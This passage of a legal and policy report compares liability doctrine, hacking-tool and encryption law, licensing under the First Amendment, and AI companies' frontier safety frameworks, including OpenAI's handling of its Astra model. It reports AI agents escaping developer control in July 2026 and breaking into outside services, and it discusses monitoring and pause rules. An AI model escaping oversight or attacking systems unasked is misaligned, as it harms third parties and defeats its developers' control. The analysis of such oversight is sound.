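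Weil likens frontier AI to a pet tiger, whose owner is strictly liable because tigers are a wild species. A developer might prefer a comparison to the ram in *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, which Open Casebook also reprints. The ram knocked down an 82-year-old Washington farmer and broke five of his ribs. In 2015 an appeal court refused to hold its owner strictly liable, because rams are normally aggressive and the same temperament makes them useful for breeding. An AI model's skill at finding software flaws is likewise both useful and dangerous. But farmers have kept rams for thousands of years and know what to expect from them, while nobody knows what to expect from a new AI model.

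### Two AI activities under the six factors

Suppose one developer publishes the weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as a skilled professional. Another company offers an ordinary chatbot that runs on the company's own machines, answers everyday questions and refuses to help with attacks.

*Risk of some harm.* If enough people use the chatbot, somebody will almost certainly be harmed, perhaps by following bad medical advice. The same is true of most mass-market products, so a court would probably look at the risk in typical use, which is low. The published model is riskier because any criminal can download it. But the Restatements cover only physical harm to people and property, so stolen passwords would not count, while a patient's death after an attack on a hospital would. Porcaro concedes that this weakens the argument, since most cyberattacks cause financial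 loss or expose data.

*Gravity.* The chatbot could contribute to deaths, but usually of one user at a time, while the published model could help someone disable a power grid or several hospitals at once.

The two activities clearly differ in how far reasonable care can reduce the risk. The chatbot company can monitor conversations, correct a fault within days and block a user. The developer that publishes its model's weights loses these controls once the weights are public. It could take precautions before publication, such as giving software maintainers time to repair flaws, but much of the risk would probably remain. The only sure precaution is not to publish. On Posner's reasoning, this counts as changing the activity rather than doing it more carefully, and strict liability exists to encourage such changes.

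Both activities are uncommon under the Chicago trial judge's reading of common usage, since few companies do either. The commentary to section 20, however, treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company does it, because the wires reach most buildings. Chatbots are now common in this sense, but publishing a model with professional hacking skills is not, although this could change quickly.

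For the place factor, the nearest equivalent is the audience, since neither activity has a location in the sense that blasting does. Giving the weights only to approved security teams is a little like blasting in open country, and publishing them to everyone is more like blasting in a city, though a court might not accept the analogy. For the chatbot, the factor could matter if the company offered it to young children.

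The chatbot's value to the community is broad and easy to demonstrate. The published model helps attackers as well as defenders and independent researchers, and which side it helps more may depend on when it is published. Ramakrishnan points out that once attackers have equally good models, publishing another could help defenders more.

The case for strict liability over the chatbot fails on the care and common-usage factors, and probably on the value factor too. The case is much stronger for the published model, but almost all the serious harm would come from criminals using it. The six factors do not mention criminals, but the gun cases suggest that many courts would protect the developer when a criminal causes the harm.

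A company that runs an agent itself cannot blame a criminal user. In that respect, the July 2026 incident fits the doctrine better than either example, because OpenAI ran the agent, just as a blaster sets off the explosives. But a court following Posner would ask whether proper containment would have prevented the break-ins. If so, the incident resembles the leaking tank car, and the victims could sue for negligence.

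### Bills and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Legislators can impose strict liability without satisfying the six factors. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026). According to the institute's summary, developing a frontier model would count as ultrahazardous only if the model caused a catastrophe, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Blasting, by contrast, is abnormally dangerous whether or not it causes harm. Victims of smaller accidents could still sue for negligence or under other existing law, but strict liability would not apply to the near misses that Weil especially wants courts to punish. Developers that publish weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any later use or modified version,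 so they presumably could not use a criminal's involvement as a defence.

Rhode Island legislators have tried a narrower approach. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* describes the 2025 bill as covering harm that the user never intended. The bill gave developers a defence if the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Developers would be liable even if they had been careful themselves, but only if the model performed worse than a careful person would have. This is close to Florida's rule for cars, with the model in place of the driver.

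In February 2026, representatives introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed it. Gilrein (2026), writing for the trade group TechNet, objected that anyone who fine-tunes a model would count as a developer, and that people who publish models would be liable for uses they cannot control. But Gilrein also says the bill would not apply if the downstream user was negligent or acted intentionally. It would therefore do little about the deliberate cyberattacks that make open weights most worrying.

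Other measures do not change the abnormal-danger doctrine. California enacted a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate the same year, would let people sue developers under rules similar to those for defective products.

Courts have mostly dealt with chatbots so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit. According to Ramakrishnan, the judge was the first to treat an AI model as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is still the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

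In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco over AI agents that got out of their developers' control. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and that other incidents included unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and want a court order rather than compensation, so a judge could rule for them without deciding whether developing AI is abnormally dangerous.

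## Hacking tools, encryption and instructions: when information is treated as dangerous

A program for breaking into computers is information, which people can copy very easily, so rules about locked storage and reporting missing stock are of little use. Lawmakers have instead made it a crime to supply tools built for hacking, restricted exports of encryption, kept nuclear weapons research secret, and punished people who teach bomb-making to someone planning an attack. In the US, such rules must also satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and may protect some software.

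### Tools designed for crime and tools suited to it

Security staff test their own networks with many of the programs that criminals use. This was a problem for the drafters of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that countries began signing in 2001. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing hacking tools. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered limiting the offence to devices designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could then hardly ever prove a case. They also rejected a rule that covered every device and relied on the owner's intent alone. They settled on devices "designed, or adapted, primarily" for committing an offence, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant specifically intended a computer crime, and authorised security testing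 is exempt.

Germany implemented the article in 2007 with section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section punishes people who make, obtain or pass on programs "whose purpose" is to spy on or intercept data, if they do so in preparation for such a crime. The maximum sentence was one year in prison and is now two. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section might make them criminally liable. One managed a company that broke into clients' networks at their request to find weaknesses. Another was a professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools and knew that a few had misused them. The third used Linux, including a network scanner called nmap that is also popular with attackers.

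In BVerfG (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because none of the three complainants was at risk of prosecution. Its main reason was that a program can be suitable for committing a crime without having that purpose. Legislators had used "suitable" in other sections of the Code, such as the one on counterfeiting equipment, but chose the narrower word "purpose" in section 202c. A program falls under that section only if someone developed or modified it to commit these crimes, and the intention must be outwardly visible, for example in how the program works or in advertising that plainly aims at illegal uses. Nmap did not qualify, even though it was useful for breaking into computers, so the professor could keep teaching with it.

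The security manager had a harder case, because his staff also collected malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written those programs to commit crimes. But he was not preparing an offence, because his clients had agreed to the break-ins.

Two computing associations told the court that the idea of a program's purpose was mistaken. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argued that purpose always depends on the situation in which the program is used. The court looked at the developer instead, which gives judges something they can investigate. Under this approach, two identical programs could have different legal status because a criminal wrote one and a tester wrote the other.

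British law depends much less on a tool's design. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply any "article", including a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking, or to obtain one for that purpose. A supplier can be guilty even without that intention if they believe the article is "likely to be used" in an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

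The Act does not define "likely". While the bill was in Parliament, the Home Office suggested that it meant a probability of 50%, according to *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. The guidance for prosecutors omitted that figure when it came out. Under the current version, the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the article solely for hacking, whether legitimate sellers offer it widely, how many people use it lawfully, and whether the supplier thought about who would get it. A supplier who sends a tool to a vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posts it openly. A mere suspicion that somebody will misuse the tool is not enough for a conviction.

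This wording matters more for AI than the German wording does. A developer that releases a capable model's weights to a million people can be almost certain that one of them will use it in an attack. That developer has committed an offence if "likely to be used" means by anybody, but almost no developer has if it means by a given recipient. The CPS questions about lawful use would probably protect the developer of a general-purpose model, but they are instructions to prosecutors and don't bind courts.

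Parliament has since created similar offences that clearly cover AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, deals with "nudification" tools that make fake intimate images of real people. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), a person faces up to three years in prison for making or supplying a program or online service for this use. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier is providing it for this use. Developers have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images without the subject's consent. The offence has applied since 29 June, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it.

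Parliament was stricter about tools for making child sexual abuse images. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) also makes it a crime to possess a tool made or adapted for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years, though the section did not take effect when the Act became law. It lacks section 99's defence of reasonable steps, which is the most interesting part of that section for AI policy because it lets a jury consider a product's safeguards as well as what the underlying model can do.

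### Encryption as a munition

For most of the 1990s, the US State Department kept strong encryption on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, and anyone who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed a licence. The government worried that foreigners would use encryption to make their messages unreadable to American intelligence agencies.

The controls relied partly on a threshold for key length. Officials readily approved mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, but were much more reluctant to approve those with longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The threshold was very clear, but it soon went out of date. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under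 three days.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but refused to let an engineer export the same code on a disk. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Computers usually run a translation of it called object code, which very few people can follow.

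Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. He sued when officials told him he needed a licence. A district court sided with him in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the same in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They objected to the licensing rules because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court.

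Mark and Scher, two researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk, warn in their legal analysis *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by an Ohio law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

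Later courts have mostly followed that second part of *Junger*. Mark and Scher list rulings that upheld restrictions on code for unlocking DVDs, files for 3D-printed guns, and the export of software that simulates a nuclear reactor. The judges disagreed about whether the software was speech, but all thought the government had a good enough reason to regulate what the software did.

The encryption controls did not last. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail products after a single review, and let people publish source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Encryption was no less useful to spies or criminals than before, but foreign companies were selling strong products, American ones were losing business, and online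 shopping needed encryption. Some export controls on software remained, and in 2026 the government issued an export order on two AI models.

### Nuclear secrets and lessons in bomb-making

The Atomic Energy Act classifies knowledge by its subject. Information about designing, making or using atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist works it out without government money or access to secrets. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would not create an undue risk.

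Physicists had tried secrecy on their own before Congress required it. Mark and Scher describe how, in 1940, American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists also measured graphite, but they got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Withholding one result may have slowed Germany's whole programme, though only because the German scientists made a mistake.

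Only one court, a federal trial court in Wisconsin, has ruled directly on whether "born secret" rules can stop a publication. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge blocked the article because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it gave complete instructions. About six months later, in September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the ruling is a weak precedent because no higher court ever considered it.

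Congress took a different approach to bomb-making instructions in 1999. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about this, if the speaker intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient plans to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry textbook author without such intent or knowledge does not break this law, even if the book contains the same facts as a terrorist's manual. In 2020 a federal court in Kansas sentenced a soldier to 30 months for sharing bomb-making instructions online, including with an undercover FBI agent.

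Section 842(p) would rarely apply to an AI company. When a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the company does not intend an attack and normally knows nothing about the user's plans. That could change if an employee read a user's announcement of an attack and still let the chatbot keep helping. An automatic filter's warning that no person had read probably would not amount to knowledge. A developer that publishes weights usually does not know who the recipients are or what they intend. The statute also does not cover hacking lessons unless they concern one of the listed weapons.

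| Question | Hacking tools, Germany | Encryption exports, US before 2000 | Restricted Data, US | Weapons instructions, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the label cover? | Programs for certain computer crimes | Encryption leaving the country | Nuclear weapons information, whoever produces it | Teaching or sharing weapons information |
| By what test? | A criminal purpose that shows outwardly | Function and strength | Subject matter | Speaker's intent, or knowledge of the recipient's plans |
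| Who decides? | Criminal courts | State Department, later Commerce | Congress, by definition | Criminal courts |
| What follows? | Up to two years in prison | A licence requirement | Secrecy, and prison for some disclosures | Up to 20 years in prison |
| How does it come off? | No standing label | Officials relax the rules | The Department of Energy declassifies it | No standing label |

### Licensing models under the First Amendment

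An American licensing requirement for releasing AI models would probably end up in court, and the developer's lawyers would probably cite *Bernstein* first. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that developers use to train models, since engineers write, teach and discuss them. They do not expect it to protect the weights, which can be trillions of numbers that nobody reads and that only instruct a machine. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit denied protection, but the *Bernstein* opinion expressly left open whether object code is protected. The comparison is still sensible, but it has less legal authority behind it than they suggest.

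They also acknowledge a good counterargument. A lift shaft is plainly a functional part of a skyscraper, but a language model's function is to produce language. They think courts would protect text people write with a model as those people's own speech. A ban on releasing the weights would take away a tool for producing that speech, so a judge might be reluctant to treat the weights as mere machinery. They advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies and design the scheme accordingly.

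If it does apply, a licensing requirement is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. It can be lawful, but only with four safeguards, which the Supreme Court developed in cases on subjects such as film censorship and parade permits.

The agency needs clear standards. A rule against "dangerous cyber capabilities" would let officials refuse any model they disliked. A rule that named the test, the tools the model could use and the score that triggers a refusal would be safer. ATF lost the rocket-fuel case because it had not set a similar number, although that case did not involve speech.

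It also has to make *prompt decisions*, within a stated time. An agency could probably do this for individual applications, but keeping the standards up to date would be harder. Mark and Scher calculate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before publication and up to another 90 afterwards, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from developers can take another 208 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this, because a test could be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

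A developer must be able to get judicial review of a refusal. Judges would presumably have to see the test results, which may show how to carry out an attack. Under the select agent programme, judges can consider evidence that the applicant never sees, but a court might be less willing to allow this where speech is involved.

Finally, the *burden is on the government* to justify a refusal. This is the most awkward requirement, because the licensing schemes usually proposed as models for AI put the burden on the applicant. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, and an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the standards. Mark and Scher likewise want AI companies to demonstrate safety before they release a model, but they do not fully explain how that fits with a burden on the government. Perhaps the law could require developers to run the tests and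 hand over the results, and the agency would then have to prove from them that the model is too dangerous. That would be lawful on their account, but it would mean releasing models whose danger was uncertain, which may be the ones that worry a regulator most.

The four safeguards are not required if the scheme is "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out particular ideas or topics, and courts are also more lenient towards such rules. A test of whether a model can break into a computer is arguably neutral, because it measures what the output does when somebody runs it. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon depends on the meaning of the text, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and restrict little more speech than necessary.

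Mark and Scher think this is possible. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered help given in coordination with named groups, which the Court distinguished from independent advocacy. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anybody. *Holder* is therefore more helpful to a government trying to stop a company from serving a known terrorist group than to one trying to stop publication.

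### Classifying AI research

Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend in court than licences for models, because courts presume that a flat ban on publication is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from printing a history of the Vietnam War, even though it was classified. The usual standard, from Justice Stewart's opinion in that case, requires harm that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable".

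Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could meet this standard, because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to the bomb's. Since then, the break-ins during OpenAI's test in July 2026 have shown that a model can attack outside services without anyone asking it to. But they did not cause irreparable damage, and the government would also have to connect any damage to a particular research paper, not to AI in general. A paper on making training cheaper could be one of hundreds that contribute to a dangerous model years later, and it would be hard to call the resulting damage direct or immediate.

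The government would also need a new statute. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on large models, is meant for securing supplies, and Mark and Scher consider it a poor basis for withholding research. They add that the need for uranium or plutonium reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a person who learned how a bomb works still couldn't build one without them. The computer chips needed to use a better training method are much easier to buy.

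### The closest precedent for a general-purpose model

The German law on hacking tools is poorly suited to general-purpose models, for much the same reason as the purpose test for explosives. It would not cover a developer who published an open model, but it would cover someone who retrained that model to break into computers and advertised it on a criminal forum, because the law applies to modifying a program as well as developing one.

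Encryption is the best precedent for releasing model weights. It was also software with mostly lawful uses, officials controlled it according to its strength, and the hardest cases involved people who wanted to publish it for everyone. Its history suggests, though not conclusively, that export controls won't contain a capability for long. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and computing power, so fewer people can get around the controls by making their own. The government also has a stronger case for controlling AI, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws can be used to attack other people. Neither difference helps the case for controls once a foreign developer has published an equally capable model.

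For a model that stays on the company's own machines, the nudification offence is a better guide. A legislator could make it an offence to supply a model that substantially helps with hacking, unless the supplier took all reasonable steps to prevent attacks. Anthropic could cite the filters on Claude Fable 5 in its defence, while a developer that published the weights of a similar model would find it much harder to defend itself. But the defence in the British nudification offence was written for tools that few people would mind losing. A company that feared prison would probably refuse most questions about software flaws, even though many of these questions come from the maintainers who have to fix the flaws.

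## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI developers already classify some of their own models as dangerous, under rules they write themselves. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, are published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The policies began as voluntary promises, but EU and California rules now require some developers to have one.

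The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, and OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it.

### What the thresholds cover

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon; or can replace "scarce human expertise" in developing new ones | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without humans | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
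| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without humans, or devises new kinds of attack | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers "at competitive costs", or the pace of AI progress doubles | High: like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; or full automation of any Google team that improves AI |

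Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools, so it depends on which other tools count. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares its models with the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines are sensible. If OpenAI compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, each might add only a little uplift, even though a novice could do far more than in 2021.

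OpenAI's framework is the most specific about the scale of harm. It covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, though for new biological and chemical weapons it gives the consequences of COVID-19 as a minimum.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though its Mythos models are known mainly for finding software flaws. The policy therefore set no capability level that Claude Fable 5 had to reach before the company added filters for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic writes that the policy is meant to cover only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles others elsewhere. That choice is legitimate, but it leaves outsiders with no published standard for checking the filters or the restricted access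 to Mythos 5.

Anthropic's research threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the change, rather than, for example, more staff. OpenAI's equivalent is an improvement the size of a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

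### From a threat to a safeguard

A company first identifies a way a model could cause serious harm, such as by helping a criminal group with ordinary skills black out a region. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, severe, measurable through tests, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be a harm that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. A blackout that cuts off hospitals would probably qualify.

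Staff then work out what a model would have to do for the plan to succeed. Nobody in this group can find unknown flaws in the grid's control software and write code to exploit them. Google DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to make such harm possible, so the threshold here is the ability to find and exploit these flaws.

The company tests whether a model has that skill. OpenAI begins with automated tests, for which it sets a warning score in advance, and can follow them with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to get the same model to do the task.

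Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" as a safety margin. They are meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If, hypothetically, the critical level corresponded to 80% on some test and models typically gained 20 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 60% or lower. When a model sets off an alert, staff examine how close it is to the critical level. They may add safeguards, and they may also move the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from that level. Moving the threshold is reasonable if it was badly placed, but a company in a hurry would be tempted to move it even if it was not.

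At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

A model at OpenAI's High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind also recommends security levels for protecting model weights from theft, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. For models that reach its cyberattack threshold, it recommends "2+", slightly above the second level. It accepts that foreign governments might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks that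 tighter security would hold back innovation too much. The drawbacks of a safeguard can therefore weaken the response to a dangerous capability without changing its classification.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

A company often has to decide which protections a model needs before its tests show clearly whether the model has crossed a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use its standard protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise it had to apply a stricter set called ASL-3, which includes filters against weapons-related requests and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 that month because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that it had.

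Criminal courts, by contrast, resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. When the BGH was unsure whether the 84-year-old woman with the petrol had accepted danger to her neighbours, it quashed her murder conviction. If the First Amendment applied, an American agency might also have to justify stopping a developer from publishing a model. Anthropic's rule is closer to drug licensing, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The British law on possessing explosives falls in between, because the prosecution must prove suspicious circumstances before the defendant has to prove a lawful purpose.

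The difference is easy to justify, because a mistaken conviction can put an innocent person in prison for life, while a mistaken classification adds unnecessary filters to a model. Those filters still do some harm, for instance when they block a student's harmless question about viruses. But Anthropic imposed the rule on itself, so it had less need for the protection that courts give a defendant.

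A regulator who adopted the same rule could not use a test result to prove that a capability is absent, because every result would be only a lower limit. Somebody would have to judge how far below the threshold is far enough, and that judgement becomes more difficult as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

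Anthropic also published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. The report was a good solution because Anthropic did much of that work without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. This approach is less useful for safeguards that inconvenience customers, since a company has more to lose by applying them unnecessarily.

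### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks in August 2026. Tests over a few days had shown large improvements in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

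In response to this doubt, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

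OpenAI slowed down in response to Astra and also to the July break-ins by other models. The targets of those break-ins included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. If the most serious kind of alarm goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This procedure applies the rule of doubt to a single training run instead of a whole model.

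On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI replaced the provisional finding with a definite one. *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. Fried (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that a broad release would follow soon but only a limited group of testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities. The designation therefore led to stronger safeguards and two levels of access rather than a ban, much like the arrangement for Fable and Mythos.

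It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it was still promising an update, and it had paused only part of its work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that the August controls were the required safeguards, and that the Critical finding was not yet definite. The framework does not specify in advance what a Critical standard must contain, so an outsider has little basis for rejecting that reply.

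OpenAI nevertheless deserves credit for announcing the doubt within a day, when waiting for certainty would have let it keep training for another three and a half weeks. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. The threshold may not have been the only cause, though, because the July break-ins had already given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten security.

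### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It grades twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. It gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

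Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject only partly explains the low scores.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |
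| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can most easily borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning, so it is hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

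The scores rate written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also involves judgement. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management proposal that the criteria follow, so companies could lose marks for taking a different approach. The scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since changed their frameworks. The study is more convincing on what the documents left out than on the exact gap between the 34% and 18% scores.

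### Thresholds that moved in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework in April 2025. The earlier framework had a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. It planned to rely on other measures, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

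The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", because the company must still do its part even if wider solutions are needed. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it describes the threshold as exploratory and the research behind it as being at an early stage. OpenAI could therefore have kept persuasion as one of its "research categories", which cover risks it cannot yet measure well. It did this with nuclear and radiological weapons, which it moved out of the closely tracked group in the same revision.

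Anthropic's changes went further, because they affected what the company commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the safety case that a developer should be able to make at each threshold, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

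Anthropic introduced the rewritten policy two weeks after describing how hard it was to rule out that a model could automate entry-level research. The current version no longer has a threshold for entry-level work, only the much higher one for replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of progress. A separate threshold serves some of the old rule's purpose by covering models that could carry out sabotage in "high-stakes settings", including AI companies.

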